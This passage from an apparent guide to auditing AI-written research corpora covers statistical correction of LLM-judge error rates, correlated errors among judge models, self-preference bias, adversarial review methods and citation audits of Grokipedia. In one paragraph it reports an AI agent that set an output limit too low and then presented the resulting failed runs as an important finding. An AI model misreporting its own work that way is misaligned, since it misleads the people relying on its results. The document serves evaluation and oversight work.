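For each claim in the sample, the auditor subtracts the judge's score from the human score. The difference is 1 for the three correct claims the judge rejected, −1 for the seven wrong claims it accepted, and 0 for the rest. The mean difference is −4/200, or −0.02. Adding this to the judge's average gives 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, so the estimated error rate is 7 percent.

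People found 6 percent of the sample wrong. The estimate for the corpus is higher because the judge accepted 96 percent of the sample but only 95 percent of the corpus, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the "difference estimator".

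The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 8.5 percent on the same data. Its standard error is 3.7 points, compared with 1.6 for prediction-powered inference and 1.7 for the direct count.

A weak judge can make prediction-powered inference less precise than a direct count. To address this, a later version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment for the difference between corpus and sample by a weight. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight is roughly the covariance of the human and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores. Here the best weight is about 0.6, which gives an error rate of 6.6 percent.

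With a large labelled sample, PPI++ is never less precise than the human labels alone. Mani and colleagues show that this guarantee can fail in small samples, because the auditor has to estimate the weight given to the judge's scores from the same few labels. For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between human and judge scores exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.07 with 200. Verdicts on claims are not normally distributed, and when errors are rare, the estimated weight depends on a handful of wrong claims.

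Using the same labels for both the weight and the estimate can also make confidence intervals too narrow. The remedy is to estimate the weight on one half of the labels and apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the two results.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. With human votes for a tenth of the comparisons (fewer than 50 per pair of models), the 90 percent intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide under Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 under ordinary prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 under PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were almost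 useless because the judges were weak, with an estimated sensitivity only 14 to 46 points above their false-positive rate.

The difference is smaller with a better judge but still matters. The table assumes 1,000 human labels, an error rate of 4.4 percent, and a judge that accepts 98 percent of correct claims and 30 percent of wrong ones:

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) | Direct random checks needed for the same precision |
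|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.78 | 700 |
| Direct count without the judge | 0.65 | 1,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.57 | 1,300 |
| PPI++ | 0.50 | 1,700 |
| Separate samples of accepted and rejected claims | 0.43 | 2,300 |

The last row uses stratified sampling with Neyman allocation. The judge's verdicts form two strata, and people check about 180 of the claims it rejected and 820 of those it accepted. This is the best use of the judge in the example, and it doesn't require estimating *s* or *α*. But the sample has to be drawn after the judge has graded the corpus, whereas the other methods can use a random sample that people have already checked.

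### How much human checking a judge saves

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. This limit applies to any unbiased correction that uses randomly sampled labels. If the judge agrees with people no more often than the text is correct, *ρ*² is at most one half, so the judge at best halves the number of labels needed, even if it grades an unlimited number of claims.

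This condition is hard to meet when a corpus is good. If 99 percent of claims are correct, a judge must disagree with people on fewer than 1 percent of them to have any chance of cutting the work by more than half. The judge in the table disagrees with people on 3.2 percent of claims, fewer than the 4.4 percent that are wrong, but PPI++ still less than doubles the value of the labels. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw that value more than double, and only when strong models judged much weaker ones.

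Choi and colleagues measured how much the Rogan–Gladen correction reduces the need for human labels with newer models. They reused the two multiple-choice tests from their work on stated confidence, MMLU-Pro (text) and MMMU-Pro (images). Each of eight models judged the answers of the other seven, giving 56 pairs per test. For each pair, they divided the number of human labels that direct random checking would need by the number needed to calibrate the judge for the same precision.

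The judge saved labels, meaning the ratio was above 1, in only six of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, with a ratio of 1.45, or about 31 percent fewer labels. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84 percent of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but the ratio was 0.25, so calibrating it would take four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly.

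Even these ratios are generous, because they assume the auditor has the ideal mix of correct and wrong answers and leave out the work of finding them. They also leave out the cost of running the judge. When Choi and colleagues included that cost, the judge was cheaper only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 across the six pairs. At $30 an hour, a ten-minute human check costs $5, so the judge would be cheaper for five of the six pairs.

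The count of six in 56 says little about a corpus of research reports. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and the models' accuracies on MMMU-Pro ranged from 27.2 to 63.5 percent. A good corpus is far more accurate, which makes it harder for a judge to save labels. Lee and colleagues derive how good a judge has to be when it is equally accurate on correct and wrong claims and the calibration set is a large random sample:

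| Share of claims that are correct | Judge accuracy needed for the Rogan–Gladen correction to save labels |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 95% | 96% |
| 99% | 99% |

On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4 percent of correct answers and 40.2 percent of wrong ones when used as a judge. If it had the same rates on a corpus where 95 percent of claims were correct, calibrating it would take about 15 times as many labels as checking the claims directly, mainly because it would reject so many correct claims.

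On the other hand, checking a claim against its source may be easier for a judge than grading a multiple-choice answer, which requires it to work out the solution itself. In a corpus where 95 percent of claims are correct, a judge that accepted 99 percent of correct claims and only 10 percent of wrong ones would cut the number of labels by about two thirds, given the ideal mix. Task difficulty made a difference in Lee and colleagues' own tests. None of seven judges met their condition on Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1-mini did on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

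The poor ratios also apply only to the Rogan–Gladen correction. For Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5, the published figures imply that PPI++ would save roughly 10 to 20 percent of the labels instead of requiring four times as many. Only the method of calculation therefore carries over to a research corpus. An auditor can label a few hundred random claims, estimate the judge's two error rates and work out whether the judge is worth using. If it isn't, the auditor can still use those labels for a direct estimate.

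### When the calibration no longer fits

Labelling is expensive, so an auditor may want to reuse a calibration set from an earlier corpus. Lee and colleagues show that if the two corpora differ only in their error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid but prediction-powered inference does not.

Suppose 15 percent of the claims in an earlier corpus were wrong, and the judge accepts 98 percent of correct claims and 30 percent of wrong ones in both that corpus and the new one. It would have accepted 87.8 percent of the earlier claims, 2.8 points more than the human graders. If it accepts 95 percent of the new claims, subtracting 2.8 points from that figure gives an error rate of 7.8 percent. The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true rate, 4.4 percent. Prediction-powered inference therefore needs a random sample from the corpus under audit.

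The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that *s* and *α* stay the same, but a new writing model can change both. If the new model's mistakes are more plausible, the judge might accept 50 percent of wrong claims instead of 30 percent. An auditor who used the old rate would report 88,000 wrong claims when there were 125,000.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large changes of this kind on MMLU-Pro. Two judges graded answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in mathematics and biology. The table shows the estimated gap between each judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, where 0 means it can't tell correct answers from wrong ones and 100 means it is perfect:

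| Subject | Judge | Gap on Gemma 3's answers | Gap on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 40 | 52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 64 | 67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 9 | 38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 18 | 53 |

Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 in biology. With one calibration set for both models, the Rogan–Gladen correction made it appear 33 points less accurate under one judge and 22 points less under the other, and neither 95 percent interval came close to zero. The raw verdicts also wrongly showed Gemma 3 behind, but only by about 12 points. PPI++ with separate calibration for each model correctly showed Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

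In mathematics, correcting both models' scores with a shared calibration set put Gemma 3 behind by 6 to 9 points, with intervals that excluded zero. Yet the models were almost equally accurate, and the judges' gaps on them didn't differ significantly. A shared correction could easily mislead a client who wants to know whether a new version of a writing agent is better than the old one. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model first and treating a small difference as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration set.

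Calibration sometimes transfers. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues assumed that each of their 14 judges had the same error rates on every model's feedback. After calibrating on human labels for five models, they estimated the share of valid comments to within 1.2 percentage points. They tested only one task on one set of programs, so the error rates had less room to vary than they would if the subject changed.

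A change of subject also causes problems for judges that state a probability instead of a verdict. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied formulas for improving the calibration of a judge's stated probabilities. Across 1,176 transfers between eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and summarising, a standard formula fitted on one task had a harm rate of 34 percent on another. Fitting a simpler formula to 16 labels from the new task reduced this to 9 percent.

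That result supports collecting new labels, but 16 are far too few to measure a false-positive rate in a good corpus. At an error rate of 4.4 percent, they would contain fewer than one wrong claim on average. Afrin and Shihab also found that the difference in accuracy between two tasks only weakly predicted whether a formula would transfer. The correlation was 0.25, and it fell to 0.09 for answers from a second model. Similar error rates in two subjects are therefore poor evidence that the judge behaves the same way in both.

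Calibration can fail even within one corpus if the labelled claims are easier than the rest. This happens when labellers skip claims with long, technical or paywalled sources, which are probably also hard for the judge. Suppose half of the wrong claims are easy, and the judge accepts 30 percent of the easy ones and 70 percent of the hard ones. Its overall false-positive rate is 50 percent, but an auditor who labelled only easy claims would use 30 percent and again report 88,000 wrong claims instead of 125,000. Prediction-powered inference would also be biased, because the labelled claims would not be a random sample.

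The auditor should therefore keep the hard claims in the random sample and report both extremes for any that stay unresolved. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that estimates can become biased or unstable when a judge performs unevenly, and allows separate error rates for different parts of the data. Each part then needs enough wrong claims of its own. At an error rate of 4.4 percent, finding 44 wrong claims in each of ten subjects would take about 10,000 random checks, or roughly 1,700 hours of work.

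## What agreement between models shows

Auditors may add a second AI judge to avoid collecting the many human labels needed to measure one judge's errors. Suppose each judge accepts 10 percent of wrong claims. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept the same wrong claim 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so about 1,000 of every 100,000 wrong claims would pass both. In practice, models tend to make the same mistakes, so more wrong claims pass, and comparing the judges' verdicts doesn't reveal them because the verdicts agree.

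False agreement is the case in which two checkers both accept the same wrong claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give its rate as

FA = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of wrong claims that the two judges accept and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes on those claims. The first term is the rate for independent mistakes, and the second is the extra overlap. For two judges at 10 percent with a correlation of 0.3, the rate is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 3.7 percent. The table also shows a weaker pair of judges that each accept 30 percent of wrong claims:

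| Correlation | Both accept, judges at 10% | Both accept, judges at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 30.0% |

In the last row, the second judge adds nothing.

Two models' mistakes can be correlated even if the models have nothing in common, because some wrong claims are harder to catch than others. Suppose a fifth of the wrong claims are hard to catch, and each model accepts half of the hard ones and none of the others. Each model then accepts 10 percent of all the wrong claims. Even if each model picks which hard claims to accept independently and at random, both accept the same 5 percent of the wrong claims on average, which is a correlation of 0.44.

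### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the models chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

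Some of this overlap is expected, because some wrong options look more plausible than others. But for the same reason, several judges are likely to miss a plausible error in a research report.

Models from the same company shared more mistakes, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the other leaderboard. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others on wrong answers about 5 points more often. More accurate models had more correlated errors even when they came from different companies. More accurate judges will make fewer mistakes, but a pair of them may share a larger proportion of those mistakes.

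Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, counting another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. But these judges answered from memory. A judge checking whether a cited source supports a claim can read the source, so it could share fewer mistakes with the model it is judging.

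*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a task closer to a support check. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified 1,000 pairs of short texts by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it.

To measure how much nine judges add, Kohli calculated the effective number of judges, which is the number of independent ones that would be equally informative:

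*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. This is the same correction as the design effect for several claims from one report. With an average correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. They gave a unanimous answer on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, so 9 percent of the unanimous verdicts were wrong. (On the other 22 items that all nine got wrong, they were split between the two wrong answers.)

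The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 percent. In two further sets of 1,000 items, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. This comparison somewhat favors the best judge, because Kohli could identify it only from the human labels, and it was not always the same model. On the first set, the average judge was right 67.5 percent of the time, so a panel is a reasonable choice for someone without labels.

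All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items (5.1 percent), but that share is a poor estimate of how often they would all be wrong on a research corpus. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some "errors" are disputable readings of a sentence. In about half of the mistakes on those 51 items, the judges saw a contradiction where there was none. In a support check, that mistake would make them all reject a good claim rather than accept a bad one.

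Newer judges also share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alongside two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. The judges graded essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and other texts on 5,003 points. Where Jev, one of the decision models, was most confident and wrong, the three language models gave the same verdict 96 percent of the time. If the errors were independent, they would have done so about 50 percent of the time.

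Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated passing the decision models' uncertain verdicts to one of the language models. Even with the best possible threshold, this was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. Many of the tasks used graded scales, which the human raters may have applied using unwritten conventions. Some of the shared errors may therefore have occurred because the models didn't know those conventions.

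### Pairing models from different families

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether using models from different families makes their errors more independent. Their test included 15 openly available models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged statements from five datasets, which covered simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text implies another, and the tone of film reviews.

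The family comparison did not use the models' written answers. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a true-or-false verdict from a model's internal activity, and tried two kinds:

| Kind of probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
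| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both probes, but false agreement fell by less than one percentage point with the first probe and rose slightly with the second. This is partly because two families had only one model each, and those two models, which could appear only in mixed pairs, were less accurate than average. Without them, mixing families lowered false agreement from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with the first probe and left it at 8.4 percent with the second.

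The formula shows why the benefit is small. If two judges each accept 21 percent of wrong claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 10.4 to 8.7 percent. Replacing one of them with a judge that accepts only 11 percent reduces false agreement to 6.9 percent, even if the correlation stays at 0.36. False agreement ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across the pairs and datasets, so an auditor would do better to test candidate judges on a sample of labelled claims than to choose them by maker.

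These results may understate the problem in an audit. The claims came from fixed datasets, and Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may correlate more when one model checks text another has written. But they turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it, and judges that reason or look things up might catch more errors.

### A test that needs no answer key

The formula requires labels, because *p*₁, *p*₂ and *ρ* all refer to claims known to be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues also devised a test that doesn't need them. The auditor pairs each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and asks both judges about each statement separately. A judge that accepts both "the bridge opened before 1940" and "the bridge did not open before 1940" must be wrong about one of them. If both judges accept both statements, they have accepted the same false one, even if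 the auditor doesn't know which it is. The rate of false agreement is at least the share of pairs with this result.

The test gives only a minimum count of false agreements because judges can be wrong without contradicting themselves. Suppose that in 100 pairs, both judges accept the false statement ten times. In six of those pairs they also accept the true statement, so the test counts six of the ten false agreements. In the other four they reject the true statement. Those answers are consistent but wrong, and nobody can tell them from correct answers without knowing the truth, however many pairs are tested.

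Gorbett and colleagues adjusted for the models' tendency to answer yes and found that the test counted between 30 and 78 percent of the false agreements in written answers, depending on the dataset. A judge trained to be consistent would rarely contradict itself, so its score could be close to zero even if it shared many errors with another judge. A low score is therefore only weak evidence in favour of a pair of judges, although a high score is a good reason to distrust them.

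The statements in each pair also have to contradict each other. "The trial included women" and "the trial included men" can both be true, so a judge that accepts both has made no mistake. Another problem is that most claims in a good corpus are true, so the false statement in most pairs is the one the auditor wrote. The test then mainly measures how the judges handle artificial negations, which may be easier or harder to reject than the writing agent's own errors.

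### Judges that favour their own text

A judge may also prefer its own text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. On average, each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Even the models with the weakest answers favoured their own. Neither the quality of the answers nor explicit knowledge of who wrote them explained the effect.

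Using a different model as the judge may not remove the bias toward AI-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, chose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, papers and films. People preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to human ones 36 percent of the time, while the five models preferred them 77 to 95 percent of the time. But the models favoured their own text over other models' text by only 1.9 percentage points (95 percent interval −0.8 to 4.6).

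The medical study may have found a larger effect because a model's answer to a medical question depends on what it treats as true. A judge that ranks its own answer first may do so because it agrees with the answer, including any mistakes. This mattered less for the product descriptions, which were all based on the same facts. Żatuchin makes a similar point about another experiment, in which models favoured passages they had written to answer a question. If this explanation is right, much of the apparent self-preference in fact-checking is a model agreeing with its own mistakes.

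Authorship labels cause a separate bias that is easy to avoid. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models score sets of story requirements. Models had picked each set from a common list, so there was no writing style to recognise. When authorship was hidden, the judges did not favour their own selections. They scored selections labelled as their own higher and those labelled as another model's lower, whether or not the labels were true. Auditors should remove model names from the reports before any judge sees them.

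### Sorting claims by verdict

Two judges are still useful for deciding where people should look. Suppose 100,000 of the 2 million claims in the hypothetical corpus are wrong. Each judge accepts 98 percent of correct claims and 30 percent of wrong ones, and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.3 on both kinds. The claims then divide as follows:

| Verdicts | Claims | Wrong claims | Share wrong |
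|---|---|---|---|
| Both reject | 67,200 | 55,300 | 82% |
| Judges disagree | 81,500 | 29,400 | 36% |
| Both accept | 1,851,200 | 15,300 | 0.8% |

A claim that both judges accept is far less likely to be wrong than one they disagree about. But they both accept so many claims that 15,300 of these are still wrong. An auditor who assumed that the judges make mistakes independently would expect only 9,000.

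Claims that the two judges disagree on are worth an editor's time, since more than a third of them are wrong. Checking all 81,500 at ten minutes each would take about 13,600 hours, so most clients would have to start with the claims that matter most. Claims that both judges reject are wrong even more often, and a person should check them before anyone deletes or corrects them.

The auditor also has to sample the claims that both judges accept, as in an elusion test. A person checking a random sample of 1,000 of them would find about eight wrong. The 95 percent interval would run from 0.4 to 1.6 percent, or about 7,500 to 29,000 wrong claims. That range includes the 9,000 expected if the judges' errors were independent, so a client who needs to rule that figure in or out must pay for a larger sample.

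### Giving reviewers different evidence

Two models that read the same bad extract from a PDF can make the same mistake, however differently they were trained. One reviewer could instead work from the cited page while another searches for independent sources without seeing the citation. For a claim about the agent's own experiment, one reviewer could read the records of the run. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment for the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Reviewers who read only the write-up could all accept that finding, but a reviewer who checked the settings would see that the limit was too low.

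*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how much access to evidence helps a model choose the best of its own attempts at a task. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 attempted tasks from five benchmarks, ten times each, including legal and financial memos, spreadsheets and computer code. Each model then tried to pick the best of its ten versions. Choosing by reading alone raised the mean score over that of the average version by 0.1 points out of 100 for Gemini and 1.0 for Claude. With access to the source files and tools for searching and calculating, the gains were 2.2 and 2.0 points.

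### Challenging what everyone accepts

Zhang and colleagues also examined 1,692 points on which Claude's answers to banking, law and consulting tasks could be right or wrong. Answers were more reliable when all ten versions agreed, but 34 percent of the 917 unanimous answers were still wrong. Where the versions differed, the most common answer was correct only 47 percent of the time, although at least one version was correct 74 percent of the time.

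The 34 percent is not an estimate for ordinary research reports, because the tasks were hard and the points were those that expert graders considered important. The ten versions also came from one model, and they probably share more mistakes than versions from different models would.

The VeriHarness system treats disputed and agreed points differently. A "resolver" lists the points on which the versions differ and looks for evidence to settle each one, such as which of two financial reports is the final version. A separate "challenger" lists possible errors in the points on which all the versions agree, then checks for them. It might recalculate a total, check a currency against the source or look for a requirement that every version missed. The same model then reviews both sets of findings in a fresh session and corrects the best version.

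Each part helped without the other, and the two together did best:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single version | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority voting | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Free-form checking and correction with the same tools | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| Challenger only | 50.0 | 52.6 |
| Resolver only | 51.5 | 54.3 |
| Resolver and challenger | 53.4 | 56.1 |

Part of the gain came from a library of short instructions about common faults. One instruction is to open any supplied documents that none of the versions had used. Without the library, Claude's score with both parts fell from 56.1 to 53.8, little better than free-form checking.

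The approach is expensive for a large corpus. Zhang and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each. At that price, ten versions of each of the 10,000 reports would cost about $400,000 before any checking. Using the method on a sample or on the most widely read reports would be more practical.

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is an older form of adversarial review. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge that may be no stronger than either decides who is right. One advantage over asking two models for their opinions is that one debater has to attack the claim even if both would have accepted it. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, debate relies on argument between models rather than evidence from the files. If neither debater finds the document that disproves the claim, the judge can only choose the more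 convincing argument.

A challenger with access to the files can also check the wrong step. In the banking, law and consulting tasks, it never rejected an answer that all ten versions had right, but it upheld some shared errors. In about 70 percent of those cases, it had checked a correct intermediate result and missed the mistake in a later step. Zhang and colleagues then had Claude write new instructions based on its past failures. On two different benchmarks, Claude added a rule against treating a recalculation as confirmation just because it matched the earlier versions.

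## Slant, omissions and contradictions across documents

A corpus can mislead even if every individual claim in it passes a check. The writing agent may favour one kind of source, leave out facts that count against its conclusions, or follow one source in one report and a conflicting source in another. To find these faults, an auditor has to compare claims with each other or with something outside the corpus.

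### What the corpus cites

A source-mix audit counts how often a corpus cites each kind of source. Software can sort all 2 million citations in the hypothetical corpus by website, so the auditor doesn't need a sample. Deciding what a good mix would look like is harder. Grokipedia is convenient to audit this way because most of its entries have a Wikipedia article to compare them with.

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech downloaded 883,858 entries within days of the launch and matched them with Wikipedia articles by title. They rated the cited websites using two sources. One is a list kept by Wikipedia's editors, which rates 880 much-discussed sites from "generally reliable" to "blacklisted". The other is a dataset that combines several expert ratings of news sites into a score from 0 to 1.

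| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites that score 0.6 or more | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The ninefold gap in the third row is partly due to length, since Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources in total and each article has more chances to include a bad one. The problem was concentrated in the entries that carry no notice crediting Wikipedia. Grok had generally rewritten these more heavily, and 11.7 percent of them cited a blacklisted site, compared with 0.9 percent of their Wikipedia counterparts. In a preview for Indicator, Mantzarlis put the number of citations to poorly rated sites at 2.6 million, or 6 percent of the total.

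Wikipedia's source ratings are a contested measure. Its editors wrote the ratings and are expected to follow them, so Wikipedia would score well even if they were unfair. Musk has called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda", and anyone who agrees would want a rival to cite fewer of the sites that its editors approve. When AFP asked xAI about the study, xAI sent an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies", and did not argue the point.

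The expert scores partly answer the objection, since they don't come from Wikipedia and support the same conclusion. But a critic of mainstream journalism could reject them too, and neither set of ratings covers most of the citations in either encyclopedia.

Sorting sources by type avoids having to rank them. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) did this for 1,000 pairs of heavily revised articles, matched between Wikipedia and Grokipedia, after starting with 72. A language model sorted nearly 600,000 citations into eight types. News made up 43.5 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9 percent of Grokipedia's. Academic work made up about 27 percent of Wikipedia's and about 10 percent of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia's share of user-generated content, such as forum comments and personal blogs, was 4.9 times Wikipedia's.

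The finding on academic work seems to conflict with that of Triedman and Mantzarlis, who counted 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited and only two among Wikipedia's. Much of the difference probably comes from the counting methods. About a tenth of the Wikipedia citations in the later study link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive. Counted by website, these are links to an online library, but Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the book itself, usually as academic. The samples also differ, since one study covered nearly every entry and the other only heavily revised ones. An auditor who counts websites should therefore check by hand what the largest ones host.

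The citation labels are themselves uncertain. A second model labelled 400 of the citations and agreed with the first on 82 percent. Two people then coded some of the citations on which the models disagreed, and agreed with each other only 30 percent of the time. The gaps between the encyclopedias are too large for errors on this scale to explain, but such errors could explain a difference of a point or two between news and opinion.

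A third way to measure source choice is by political leaning. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025; published in *PNAS* in May 2026) matched 17,790 of the 20,000 most-edited Wikipedia pages to Grokipedia counterparts. It scored the political leaning of the news outlets each article cites, using data on who shares their stories on social media (Dolan, 2026, *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable, and cite fewer sources*). Overall, both encyclopedias drew mainly on left-leaning outlets. But in the roughly 66 percent of articles that Grokipedia had rewritten extensively, its sources shifted to the right, mostly in history and religion and in literature and art. An average over the whole corpus would have hidden this shift, so an auditor should report the source mix by subject.

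An outlet's leaning is only indirect evidence about the text that cites it, because a hostile article can cite a friendly newspaper for its dates. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, instead had four AI judges read whole articles about 1,394 politicians and rate each from strongly biased against its subject to strongly biased in favour. On average, the judges rated 39 percent of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7 percent of Wikipedia's. They rated Grokipedia as more favourable to politicians on the economic right, and Wikipedia as more favourable to those with liberal views on gay rights and immigration.

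The percentages mean little because they depend so much on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 found bias in 85 percent of the Grokipedia articles and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 16 percent. The comparison is more reliable, since all four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia the more biased of the two. The judges' instructions defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's policy does, but removing that definition left 86 percent of ratings unchanged in a test on 100 pairs. But nobody compared the ratings with human ones, and four models that share a political leaning could all be wrong in the same direction.

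These results also describe Grokipedia only as it was when each study sampled it. In 69 articles that Mehdizadeh and colleagues captured twice, the share of news sources fell by 3.6 percentage points between November 2025 and September 2026. None of these studies covers version 0.3, which came out around 1 October 2026 according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026).

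Most research corpora have no human-written counterpart, such as Wikipedia, to be compared with. An auditor can instead pick a random sample of topics, find human-written surveys on them, and compare the surveys' reference lists with those in the corpus. The auditor should choose the surveys and any site ratings before looking at the corpus, and publish the share of citations that the ratings don't cover.

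### What the corpus leaves out

A random sample of claims can't reveal an omission, because a missing claim can't be selected. Finding omissions requires a separate sample of topics and an outside standard for what a report on each topic should contain.

| Standard | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's outline | Missing subtopics | A report can have the right heading with little under it |
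| An expert's list of key facts | Missing findings | Another expert might choose different facts |
| An independent review of the topic | Missing studies or conclusions | The review may be out of date, or the agent may have copied it |

Suppose the auditor draws 50 of the 10,000 reports at random. For each, a specialist sees only the report's question and lists 20 facts that any good answer would include. A second person looks for those facts in the report. If the 50 reports contain 840 of the 1,000 facts, the estimated coverage is 84 percent. Omissions within a report tend to share a cause, such as a database the agent never searched. With a correlation of 0.2 between facts from the same report, the 95 percent interval runs from about 79 to 89 percent.

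The specialist has to write the list of key facts before reading the report, because a fluent report can make its own selection of facts look natural. It also helps to mark in advance which side of the question each fact favours. In the earlier example, a report describes three successful drug trials and omits five in which the drug had no effect. If ten of the 20 key facts favour the drug and ten count against it, and the report includes nine of the first group and four of the second, its overall coverage is 65 percent, which could also describe a report that was merely incomplete. Coverage of 90 percent of the favourable facts and 40 percent of the unfavourable ones is evidence of slant, and if the same gap recurs across 50 reports, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

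Longer texts score higher on coverage, so coverage scores are useful only alongside an error rate. Adair found many errors in Grokipedia's long entry about him and none in Wikipedia's short one. He still credits Grokipedia with context that Wikipedia often lacks, and thinks AI is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet. Grokipedia might well score higher than Wikipedia on a list of key facts, despite being less accurate.

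The Grokipedia studies cover omission only briefly. Tuquero noticed that entries often omit context found in the Wikipedia version, but didn't count how often. Yasseri and Mohammadi state that their automated comparison doesn't cover selective omissions.

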